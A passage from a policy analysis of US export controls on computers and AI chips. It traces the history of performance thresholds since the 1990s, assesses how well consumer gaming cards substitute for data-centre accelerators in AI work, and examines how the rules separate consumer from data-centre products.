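The United States faced a similar problem thirty years ago with whole computers. The Commerce Department scored them by "composite theoretical performance", a peak speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers, which are described in *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Exports to tier 2, which included much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Limits were lower for the 50 countries in tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Sales to tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Iraq, were practically forbidden.

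Ordinary processors improved so fast that the tier 3 limits could not last.

| Announced | Licence limit for tier 3 countries (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions to the export limit on computer performance since 1993, which together raised it nearly a thousandfold. The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002, while the performance score of Nvidia's flagship gaming card rose less than fourfold in the six years to January 2025. BIS would therefore have to revise a chip limit less often today than this precedent suggests.

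Congress had made revisions harder in November 1997, in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998. The President now had to justify each higher limit in a report on whether other countries sold such computers, all the military uses for machines between the old limit and the new one, and how those uses would affect national security. Exporters had to notify Commerce before shipping a fast computer to a country of concern, and if the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The present notice procedure for high-end gaming chips works much the same way. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 computers for sensitive countries, nearly half for China, and GAO found that only 141 had required a licence.

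Apple ran into the delays with the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer launched on 31 August 1999 that scored above 2,000 MTOPS. President Clinton had announced higher limits in July, but part of the change had to wait about six months under the new law. The G4 was a dual-use product that needed a notice or a licence for some destinations. Apple used the restrictions in an advertisement that showed tanks surrounding the computer while a narrator wrongly said the government had classified it as a weapon.

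Japan had a similar case in April 2000, a month after Sony began selling the PlayStation 2 there. The trade ministry required permission to export shipments worth more than 50,000 yen, little more than the price of one console, because it was concerned that the graphics processor could help guide a missile. Sony still launched the console in the United States and Europe that autumn. Both machines were consumer products, not supercomputers by the standards of their day, but their peak speed had reached thresholds that officials had set with other equipment in mind.

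### How officials chose the new limits

To set the August 2000 limit, officials asked the industry what it would soon be selling in bulk. The fastest mass-market processor then scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers expected one scoring 6,100 by the autumn. They also expected eight-processor computers scoring 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. The President's report called such machines uncontrollable, and the administration set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS.

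GAO objected to nearly every part of this. Its 2000 report noted that people were already linking ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, so controlling single machines could not keep that much computing power from anyone. The President's report mentioned 22 military applications but did not include an explanation of how any of them would affect American security. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

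Part of the trouble was that nobody had information on which countries could make productive use of fast computers, or for what. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Patrick Homer wanted to find this out for their 1998 Stanford University study, but according to GAO, they asked the national security agencies and received few answers. The administration still relied on the study when it told Congress that there was little danger of most tier 2 and tier 3 countries using such computers for military purposes.

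The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 relied on a forecast that proved wrong. The administration told Congress that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available early that year, and named ten companies that would make them, including Dell, IBM and Japan's NEC. GAO contacted the companies and found in May that only one, Unisys, was producing such a server. Commerce had not done its formal study of foreign supply. Its officials said the industry had made its case informally.

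The government was also divided over clusters. The State Department thought clusters had made fast computers impossible to control, but a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not provide capabilities comparable to a single high-performance machine. Scientists at the Los Alamos National Laboratory had told GAO that clusters were fairly easy to build but much harder to run.

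### A new measure, and another rising limit

By then few people still defended MTOPS, and on 24 April 2006 "adjusted peak performance" replaced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains the change. The old score counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could now do quickly for video and sound, so it overstated the scientific ability of ordinary computers by up to a factor of two. The new score counts only 64-bit operations. It multiplies their rate by 0.9 for vector processors (designed to work on long lists of numbers at once) and by 0.3 for others, and gives the result in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of operations a second.

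BIS set the new limit at 0.75 WT after considering which computers the Defense and Energy Departments were using and which clusters China had already built, some of which ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. It aimed to stop controlling common machines and concentrate on special-order ones. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (June 2006) still concluded that the justification "Does Not Fully Address" the requirements of the 1998 act.

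TPP reverses the choice BIS made in 2006. It counts short-number operations because AI uses them, although consumer products do them best. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (2024), the RTX 4090 D performs only 1.15 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so it scores about 1 WT at most on the older measure. An H100 scores about 60, nearly sixty times as much, but its TPP is little more than three times the gaming card's. The older measure would be useless for controlling AI chips, but it does distinguish gaming cards from supercomputers.

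Changing the measure did not stop the limit from going out of date. The United States agrees its computer limit with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export lists and revise them every year. The members raised the limit several times, and American rules followed in 2012 (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*) and 2016 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*). By 2022 the limit was 29 WT, and large servers for banks and hospitals were approaching it. It rose to 70 WT on 14 March 2023. The Bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) says that this left room for "a few years' growth" and would not change the number of licence applications.

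The limit for computers rose 93-fold from 2006 to 2023. BIS published the latest increase four months after it introduced a limit for AI chips, and it has not raised the AI chip limit.

### Four ways to set the line

The simplest course is to leave the threshold unchanged. Manufacturers can then plan years ahead, and nobody has to lobby for the next increase. Another argument for a fixed threshold is that old chips do not become harmless when new ones appear, because better algorithms let the same hardware do more. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) expected models to improve with both the scale and the efficiency of their development. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly used a few thousand H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and compensated for the slower links with better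 software. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given task every year, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 could do in 2026 what would have taken sixteen such chips in 2022.

Improving algorithms are a strong reason not to raise the limit automatically. But if a chip's danger depends on what it can do with current algorithms, keeping that danger constant means lowering the limit every year, which is more than supporters of this argument usually want. A falling limit would soon cover gaming cards that millions of people already own. The argument is also weaker if the aim is to stay ahead, because the leading developers can use the better algorithms too, and on faster chips. Meanwhile, a fixed limit covers more and more gaming cards, and officials spend more of their time on them.

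A yearly review would let BIS weigh these considerations instead of leaving the outcome to the pace of chip design. BIS could look at new number formats, how people use the cards, and whether an 80-class card over the limit is any cause for concern. The Wassenaar members already review their lists every year. But reviews of the computer controls went wrong even though the law spelled out what they must contain. Manufacturers had the sales forecasts and a reason to press for higher limits, while the agencies never collected the evidence on military use that might have weighed against raising them. To do better with gaming cards, BIS would need its own data on who buys them and what for. The law also still requires 60 days' notice to Congress before the computer limit for tier 3 goes up. A yearly review followed by such a delay could leave a new card's export status unresolved for months, as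 happened to the G4.

BIS could remove the need for judgement by defining the limit as a share of the performance of the best chip on the market, so that it rose automatically. In 2000, GAO collected several proposals for indexing of this kind, including a licence requirement for any computer fast enough to enter the list of the world's 500 most powerful, and a plan from Sandia National Laboratory to base the limit on processors that had recently gone into mass production. Supporters liked the 500 list because it used a public test and would not jump whenever one new chip appeared. A government official objected that an index based on sales had nothing to do with national security.

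That objection is strong for today's chips. The original limit was about 30 percent of the H100's score. The same share of the B300's score is about 17,000, which would exempt every gaming card as well as the H100 and H200, which score 15,832 each. Anyone who thinks an H100 is as useful to a foreign army now as it was in 2022 will find that unacceptable. An index would also give Nvidia some control over the limit, because a chip with an unusually fast 4-bit mode would raise it for everyone. BIS has already moved some way in this direction, using judgement instead of a formula. Its January 2026 policy allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000, which is 37.5 percent of the B300's score.

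The last method is to check what buyers can get elsewhere. If a foreign company sells an equivalent product, an American control reduces American exports and achieves little. This reasoning was behind the increases in Clinton's last year in office. The Register (2001) reported that officials argued buyers could always find such computers in other countries. GAO thought they exaggerated, and its *Export Controls* (1999) pointed out that American companies and their partners overwhelmingly dominated the market for most high-performance computers.

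The same doubt applies to graphics cards, where Nvidia and AMD are both American. Under the official test, a product has foreign availability if non-American sources offer products of comparable quality in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. Del Sozzo and colleagues rate Nvidia's H200 as only marginally more powerful than the Ascend 910C, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, so China can make something well beyond any gaming card. But they put Huawei's production at 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and expect it to fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. Officials would therefore lift controls on gaming cards immediately if they considered only quality, but might keep them for years if they considered only quantity.

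All four methods still require a TPP limit, and there is not much room left to set one. A limit that exempts the RTX 5090 but still covers the H100 has to lie between 6,704 and 15,832. The gaming flagship would pass the H100's score in 2029 at its average growth rate and on the fast schedule, or in about 2035 at the latest rate and on the slow schedule. After that, no single TPP limit could exempt the newest gaming card and still cover the H100, which the controls were written to stop.

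## What consumer cards can and cannot do in AI work

A gaming card with the H100's TPP would still be a poor substitute for an H100 in some kinds of AI work. Consumer cards are good at running finished models of moderate size, and surprisingly good at fine-tuning (adapting a finished model with new data). They fall furthest behind the H100 in large-scale training from scratch.

### Running a model

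A processor running a language model reads the user's prompt in one pass, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rereading the model's weights, its learned numbers, for each one. The RTX 5090 can read 1,792 GB a second from memory, so a model that fills 16 GB can produce at most 112 tokens a second for one user. A server can produce far more in total by answering many people at once, because it reads the weights once to produce everyone's next token. Each conversation also takes up memory, so memory size limits how many people a card can serve as well as which models it can run. Memory bandwidth limits how fast it can write.

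Measurements come close to that ceiling. In *Silicon Showdown*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on an RTX 5090 and got 92 tokens a second at 16 bits per weight. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a technique called quantisation, raised the speed on the same card to 151 tokens a second.

Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, concluded that consumer cards could replace cloud services for most small-business work, except where people need quick answers about long documents. They tested the RTX 5060 Ti, 5070 Ti and 5090 with four models of 8 to 27 billion weights, in 79 configurations and with up to 256 simultaneous requests. Rounding the models' numbers to 4 bits made the cards 1.6 times as fast and reduced quality by 2 to 4 percent. Electricity cost 0.1 to 4 cents per million tokens, and the hardware added 1 to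 5 cents.

Direct comparisons with accelerators are scarcer and weaker. Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown* (2026), a blog post, relays a test by RunPod, a cloud company that rents out graphics cards. An RTX 5090 handling eight requests at a time produced 5,841 tokens a second, 2.6 times as many as an A100. If these were all output tokens, the card would have had to read the model's weights 730 times a second, which is possible only if the model fills less than 2.5 GB. Either the model was tiny or the count includes the tokens in the prompts. The RTX 5090's lead can't come from reading weights faster, because the A100 has slightly more memory bandwidth. The lead is probably real for prompts and small models, but it is weak evidence about writing long answers with a big model. For that work, the H200, with a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, should be about 2.7 times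 as fast as the RTX 5090.

Performance drops sharply when a model doesn't fit in a card's memory. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, needs around 40 GB even when each weight is stored in 4 bits, but the RTX 5090 has only 32 GB. Users can round the weights further, to 2 or 3 bits, but this damages the model. They can also leave part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, but Javat and Kazakov found that this cut speed by more than 90 percent. Apple's desktop computers avoid the problem because their processor and graphics units share one pool of memory, which can be as large as 512 GB. They are slower on small models, but the 96 GB machine in the same tests ran an 80-billion-weight model at 4 bits with no trouble. Buyers could still use these computers if controls covered only graphics cards.

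### A model that needs several cards

Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion weights and uses about 22 billion of them for each token. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, the weights take up 470 GB. The 4-bit format also stores scaling factors, which bring the average to about 4.5 bits per weight. The table gives the smallest number of chips that can hold the weights.

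| Format | Size of the weights | RTX 4090 (24 GB) | RTX 5090 (32 GB) | H200 (141 GB) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16-bit | 470 GB | 20 | 15 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 235 GB | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 4-bit | 132 GB | 6 | 5 | 1 |

These minimums leave little memory for users' conversations. A conversation of 32,000 tokens takes about another 6 GB, so a single H200 would have room for only one. A small service could realistically use eight RTX 5090s or two H200s. Either set could hold the 4-bit model and at least twenty conversations of that length. The eight gaming cards draw 4.6 kilowatts, compared with 1.4 for the two H200s, and have 1.7 times their combined TPP. They are also far cheaper to buy. Knoop and Holtmann put an RTX 5090 at $2,000 and an H100, the H200's predecessor, at more than $25,000.

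How much the traffic between cards affects speed depends on how the operator divides the model. The simplest way is to give each card a block of layers. For each token, one card then sends the next only about 8 kilobytes, and all seven transfers take roughly a tenth of a millisecond. Reading the 22 billion active weights takes 6.9 milliseconds, so the traffic barely affects speed. However, with a single user, only one card works at a time. Eight cards therefore produce about 145 tokens a second, the same as one card with enough memory would, while an H200's ceiling is close to 390. With many users, the operator can keep all the cards busy.

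The alternative is to split every layer across all eight cards, so that they read their shares of the weights simultaneously. That cuts the reading time to 0.9 milliseconds, but the cards must combine their results twice in each of the model's 94 layers, or 188 times per token. Gaming cards have no NVLink, and Nvidia's standard driver makes them pass data through the computer's main memory. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of 14.3 microseconds per transfer on the team's RTX 5090 servers. Even if each exchange involved only one such delay, the cards would spend 2.7 milliseconds per token waiting, and eight of them would be less than twice as fast as one. Long prompts take longer still, because the cards must exchange results for every token in the prompt. At the speed the team measured for eight cards, these exchanges would add about 1.8 seconds for a 10,000-token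 prompt.

Much of this handicap comes from the software. Luo, Cui and colleagues used a modified driver that let the cards exchange data directly, and the delay fell to 0.4 microseconds. The speed of combined exchanges among eight cards rose from 14.75 to 27.34 gigabytes a second, still far below NVLink's speed.

Splitting a model across more chips than necessary wastes money on accelerators too. In a test with Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports that doubling the hardware from two A100s to four raised output by only a third, from 2,347 to 3,133 tokens a second. The cost per million tokens rose from $0.87 to $1.30, although each figure comes from a single run. Owners of consumer cards have to split models this way because each card has so little memory, and larger models need more cards. Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI described in 2026 as the most capable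 open model on its index, belongs to a family of models with about a trillion weights. At 4.5 bits each, the weights alone would fill eighteen RTX 5090s, in at least three ordinary eight-card servers, and serving users would take additional memory.

### Fine-tuning

Training takes much more memory than running a model. Besides the weights, the hardware must store a correction for each weight and the running averages that the training method uses to decide how much to change it. With the usual method, the total is 16 bytes per weight, so a model of 8 billion weights needs 128 GB, four times what an RTX 5090 has.

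The usual solution is to keep most of this in the server's main memory and load it onto the cards a few layers at a time. This used to be slow on gaming cards, and one common tool spent about 70 percent of its time on communication. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets any free card take the next group of layers. On a server with eight RTX 4090s, it ran 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best earlier software, with no change to the hardware.

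Luo, Gao and colleagues then compared their RTX 4090 server with one containing eight A800s, the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. They tested four models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion weights. On every model, the RTX 4090s running RoundPipe reached at least 76 percent of the speed that the A800s reached with existing software. The paper puts the price of an RTX 4090 at roughly 80 percent less than an A100's. If an A800 costs about as much as an A100, the gaming cards did about 3.8 times as much work per dollar spent on cards. The comparison somewhat favours the RTX 4090s because the A800s were running older software. RoundPipe made the A800s up to 47 percent faster on the larger models.

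The same eight RTX 4090s also fine-tuned Qwen3-235B using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This took 750 GB of main memory, which requires a well-equipped server rather than a gaming computer, but a university department or a start-up can afford one. Of the three kinds of work, fine-tuning gives the best case for treating consumer cards as substitutes for accelerators, because eight cards are enough and the 2023 controls keep the accelerator they compete with out of China.

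### Training from scratch

Luo, Cui and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Pengcheng Laboratory in China recently published the first serious training run on gaming cards alone. They trained Puro-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, first with 24 RTX 5090s and then with 96. The run took 17.6 days and 22,514 card-hours, which they price at about $6,900. The model performs nearly as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model from 2024.

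| | RTX 5090 | A100 | H200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16-bit training speed (trillion operations/s) | 209.5 | 312 | 989.5 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Link between cards in a server | 128 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Cost per hour | $0.31 | $1.79 | $4.00 |

On these figures, the RTX 5090 does 2.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar as the H200, but the prices aren't comparable. The team calculated the RTX 5090's price by spreading the cost of its hardware and electricity over five years, while the A100 and H200 prices are commercial rents, which include the owner's profit. Still, the H200 is 4.7 times as fast, so the RTX 5090 is cheaper for the same amount of arithmetic as long as it costs less than about 85 cents an hour. The $6,900 also leaves out networking, storage, failed runs and salaries.

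Puro-2B suits gaming cards because it is small. Two cards could hold a complete copy of the model and its training state, and separate copies need to communicate only once per step. But when the cluster grew from 24 cards to 96, each card's useful speed fell from 238 to 192 trillion operations a second because the cards spent more time synchronising. A model the size of Qwen3-235B would need 3.8 terabytes for its training state. Holding one copy would take 27 H200s or 118 RTX 5090s, and the RTX 5090s would have to exchange data constantly over slow links.

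Frontier training is thousands of times larger than the Puro-2B run. Puro-2B took about 1.7 × 10^22 operations, while the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights began at 10^26. If the cards kept up the speed they managed in the 96-card cluster, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 67,000 RTX 5090s for three months. That number is optimistic, since speed per card was already falling at 96 cards. The 67,000 cards alone would draw 38 megawatts, as much as a sizeable data centre. If each failed once in five years on average, one would break down roughly every 40 minutes, and in an ordinary training run all the others have to wait while the operator replaces it or restarts from a saved copy. Accelerators fail too, but the operator needs fewer of them.

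### Training over the internet

A buyer who can't assemble a large cluster might try to link many small ones. The obstacle is bandwidth, because home and office connections are thousands of times slower than NVLink. Researchers have made quick progress on this by letting each site work longer between exchanges and by compressing the data the sites exchange.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind, in which an average of about 17 sites at a time trained a model with 72 billion weights. Each site computed for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates that it had compressed more than 146-fold, so the hardware was computing 94.5 percent of the time. The figure was about 82 percent for INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run that trained a much smaller model. Covenant-72B scores about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster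 in 2023.

| Run | Weights | Hardware | Connection | Efficiency |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | Internet | 82% of time computing |
| *Subspace Networks* (2025) | 8 billion | 64 L4s in 8 machines | 60–350 megabits/s | As fast as at a single site |
| *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) | 2 billion | 16 separate L40S cards | Internet | Up to 33% less communication than earlier methods |
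| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 17 sites with at least 8 B200s each | 500 megabits/s down, 110 up | 94.5% of time computing |

None of these runs used gaming cards, but two used cards with the same chips as gaming cards. *Subspace Networks* (2025) describes training on the L4, which has the same chip as the RTX 4070 Ti, in four regions across three continents. The run was as fast as one in a single cloud region when it used compression, and 13 times slower when it didn't. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a run on the L40S, which has the same chip as the RTX 4090 and twice the memory. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model with 107 billion weights over links of one gigabit a second, about the speed of a good home connection.

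True consumer hardware has a shorter track record. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a volunteer project that took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken eight V100s, Nvidia's 2017 accelerators, more than three months. The volunteers' combined hardware was therefore equivalent to about 35 V100s. The paper also mentions a public run in 2025 of a model with 7.5 billion weights.

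These results show that slow connections matter less than they did, which makes memory the main limit. Connection speed matters even less for slow cards, because they spend longer computing between exchanges, while each exchange takes the same time. Every site in the Covenant run held the whole model, which takes about 36 RTX 5090s at 16 bytes per weight. Methods that spread one model over several sites, as in *Subspace Networks*, avoid this requirement, but the largest published examples have around 8 billion weights. Covenant-72B took roughly a two-hundredth of 10^26 operations. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) thought it unlikely that training across large numbers of home computers would ever be feasible. That still looks right for frontier models, but it is already too pessimistic for models of a few billion weights.

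### How soon frontier ability reaches one card

Someone with a single card can run a capable model without training one, because companies publish the weights of such models. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on one RTX 5090 matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, published in July 2025, scored 53 on a combined index of intelligence tests. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

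Epoch AI's estimate has held up fairly well on tests. In May 2026 the blog Intelligibberish (2026) listed Qwen 3.6 27B as running on an RTX 4090 at 30 to 40 tokens a second, with a score of 77.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Anthropic had announced the same score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The blog is a weak source, and the score may not be for the 4-bit version that fits on the card, but the eight-month gap is within Epoch AI's range.

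Open models are closer to the frontier when they don't have to fit on a home card. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they had trailed the best closed models by four months on average, and its *Open-weight models* page gives about three months for an estimate in October 2025. Those figures don't apply to home cards, because the leading open models are now too large to run on them. Osman, who works on local AI, predicted in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) that a model as capable as GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, would run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Together these imply a lag of about 21 months, nearly twice Epoch AI's upper figure. One practitioner's guess is thin evidence, but there is a reason to expect the gap to widen. The best models now work as agents,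 reading and writing at length over hours, often many at once, which takes memory and bandwidth as well as a capable model. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer accelerators have improved most in memory and in the links between chips, where gaming cards are weakest.

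Based on its original finding, Epoch AI expected in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that any ability that appeared at the frontier would become widely available, without restrictions, in under a year, which would complicate regulation. This makes a gaming card more useful to a hostile buyer every year, which strengthens the case for export controls. But the improvement comes from published weights, which will also run on the millions of cards already abroad, and a licence for new cards would not affect those.

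### Who uses consumer cards for AI

The best-documented users are researchers, and several of them are in China. Both main studies of training on gaming cards come from Tsinghua University. The Puro-2B team thanks a Chinese investment company, Yanfu Investments, for its computing resources, and says "policy and cost constraints" put Nvidia's newest data-centre accelerators out of reach. This is direct evidence that a Chinese laboratory chose consumer cards partly because it couldn't get accelerators. It doesn't show how the RTX 5090s, which exceed the consumer exclusion's limit, reached China.

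Small cloud companies also use consumer cards. Luo, Cui and colleagues write that Nvidia's licence terms keep the RTX 5090 out of most public rental services. But Knoop and Holtmann rented all their cards through Vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out their own machines, and RunPod tested the RTX 5090 as part of its business, so the terms evidently discourage these rentals without stopping them. Aarne and Petrie observe that large companies avoid consumer cards for legal and practical reasons, even though the cards may be more cost-effective.

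None of these works documents a purchase by the Chinese military. They describe what a university laboratory can do with 8 to 96 cards, and an army could presumably do the same. Only procurement records or intelligence could establish whether the Chinese military does so, and whether it would be hindered without the cards.

### The consumer share of the world's AI computing power

Nobody seems to have measured this share directly. The best starting point is Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use in *How to Catch a GPU*. The count excludes consumer cards, so any figure for them has to be assumed. The calculation below treats each of the 20.2 million chips as one H100, which is crude because the newest accelerators are several times as fast and many older ones are slower.

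One RTX 5090 equals 0.42 of an H100 by TPP and 0.21 by 16-bit training speed. Suppose, generously, that people own 10 million flagship gaming cards of that speed. If all of them did AI work, they would make up 17 percent of total AI computing capacity by TPP, or 9 percent by training speed. If one in ten did, they would make up about 2 percent by TPP, or 1 percent by training speed. A hundred million cheaper cards with an average TPP of 1,500 would in theory add the equivalent of another 9.5 million H100s, but they sit in separate homes, most have too little memory for a large model, and their owners use them for games.

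The share is probably also shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Matching that by TPP would take 4.7 million RTX 5090s.

Consumer cards can make up a much larger share of computing power in some countries than they do worldwide. The same count attributes 1.12 million chips to China without tracing them to particular companies. If Chinese laboratories and small clouds ran 100,000 RTX 5090s, the cards would add 0.2 percent to the world total by TPP, but nearly 4 percent to China's. That second figure would be higher if most of China's chips were slower than an H100, as the H20 is by TPP. In a country with few or no accelerators, a few thousand gaming cards could provide most of the computing power its researchers have.

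## How the rules separate consumer products from data-centre products

The consumer exclusion is the note that exempts the RTX 4070 Ti from 3A090 but not the L4, which uses the same chip. It depends on what a product is for as well as how fast it is. This makes it one of the hardest parts of the chip rules to apply, because anyone can look up a chip's speed on a data sheet, but people can disagree about a product's purpose.

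### The exclusion and BIS's reasons for it

The note's two conditions, on purpose and on TPP, give four possible outcomes for a chip that meets the numerical tests in the entry.

| | TPP below 4,800 | TPP of 4,800 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Neither designed nor marketed for data centres | Outside 3A090 | In 3A090.a, but the exporter can use the notification exception |
| Designed or marketed for data centres | In 3A090.a (licence) or 3A090.b (notification exception), depending on density | In 3A090.a (licence) |

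The name "consumer exclusion" is slightly misleading, because the note does not require the buyer to be a consumer. BIS called the excluded products "non-datacenter integrated circuits". A chip for a hospital scanner or an engineer's workstation can qualify, just as a gaming chip can. An excluded chip may still need a licence under another entry.

In the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to keep the expanded thresholds from covering more and more chips that were not for data centres. The RTX 4070, 4070 Ti and 4080 were already on sale and would have been controlled immediately, although BIS described the problem as a future one.

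In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the exemption would allow exports of chips "for consumer applications". For the few gaming chips above 4,800, BIS wanted notice of shipments so that it could see where they went and prevent misuse. It also asked the public how to refine the exclusion to free more chips that would not raise concerns about training large AI systems. That reasoning fits training, which gaming cards are bad at, but is weaker for running finished models, which they do well.

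Public comments seem to have had little to do with the separation between consumer and data-centre products. BIS sorted the comments on its 2022 rule into 78 topics, and only one mentioned consumer technology. The commenter warned that the United States would struggle to keep a large lead if it stopped companies from selling consumer technology worldwide. BIS replied that it would review the controls regularly, including their thresholds, but did not address consumer products. The 2022 rule had left gaming cards alone and commenters had not yet seen the density test, which helps explain the lack of interest.

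In another reply in the same document, BIS wrote that it wanted to avoid impairing civilian trade, but that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian technology to military use, made it hard to tell which sales would stay civilian. In a further reply, it refused to exempt civilian products containing a single controlled chip, since buyers could use them to get round the rule. A gaming computer with an RTX 5090 is therefore not exempt just because it is a consumer product.

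### What "designed" and "marketed" mean

A chip loses the exclusion if a company designed it for data centres or markets it for them. Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary for export administration at BIS, confirmed this reading in late 2023. Tom's Hardware quotes Kendler as saying that even without such marketing, "the item may still be designed for data center use", based on its technical characteristics.

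The word "designed" makes the product's features relevant. A server card usually has no fans and is slim enough for several to sit side by side, and it often has no sockets for a screen. A gaming card has its own fans, a cooler that may block the neighbouring slots, and several screen sockets. An engineer can check all of this without asking the manufacturer. But BIS did not publish a list of deciding features with the rule, so nobody can be sure how many of them a card must have to count as a data-centre product.

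"Marketed" refers to how the seller presents a product in product pages, data sheets, lists of approved servers and conversations with customers. This evidence is easy to find, but the seller controls it and can change it quickly. The design test limits the effect of such changes, because an Nvidia L4 renamed "GeForce" would still be a slim card without fans. The marketing test covers the opposite case, in which a company sells an ordinary gaming card as server equipment.

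BIS has not specified whose marketing counts. Suppose Nvidia sells the RTX 5080 for games, and an independent company puts eight of them in a rack and advertises the result as an AI server. That company is plainly marketing a data-centre product, but it is less clear whether the chips have lost the exclusion, since Nvidia never marketed them for data centres. The reading that best fits the rule's purpose is that the server builder's exports are controlled and Nvidia's are not, though an exporter would be unwise to rely on it without asking BIS.

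The exclusion depends on where a product is meant to be used, and only indirectly on what it is meant to do, so advertising a card for AI does not by itself make it a data-centre card. Nvidia lists "AI TOPS" figures for its gaming cards, for example, but someone who runs a language model at home is not running a data centre.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

American export law leaves companies to classify their own products, though they can ask BIS for a formal ruling if they are unsure. The exporter of a card with a total processing performance below 4,800 may therefore decide for itself that the exclusion applies and ship the card. BIS then reviews the decision only if something later draws its attention.

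BIS gets more information when a card scores 4,800 or above and the exporter has to give notice. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), the notice must include the TPP, the performance density, and a data sheet or similar document that shows, from the product's design and marketing, whether it is meant for data centres or for consumers. The main evidence for both tests is therefore likely to be a document the manufacturer wrote. An official can compare it with the physical product, but would need a reason to doubt it.

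The same guidance rules out a public list of eligible chips, because BIS also considers the buyer, the use and the quantity. Those factors are a sensible reason not to promise approval in advance, but they don't justify withholding a list of the products BIS regards as data-centre products, since that classification doesn't depend on the buyer.

### One chip in a server card and a gaming card

The exclusion gives a defensible result in its clearest test, the comparison between the L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti. The RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, is faster, so a rule based on speed alone would control it first. But the L4 has 24 GB of memory, twice as much as the gaming card, and uses 72 watts rather than 285. A company can fit many L4s into one server without special power or cooling, which makes the L4 far better suited to the workaround that BIS wrote the density test to prevent.

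The exclusion covers the RTX 4070 Ti only if officials look at finished products. The note refers to integrated circuits, and Nvidia evidently designed the chip in the RTX 4070 Ti and the L4 for both consumers and data centres. A strict reading of "designed" would therefore deny the exclusion to the RTX 4070 Ti and to any other gaming card that shares its chip with a server card. BIS does not seem to read the note that way. In its guidance, it asks for a model name and for how "the item" is marketed, which treats the L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti as separate items.

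### Workstation cards

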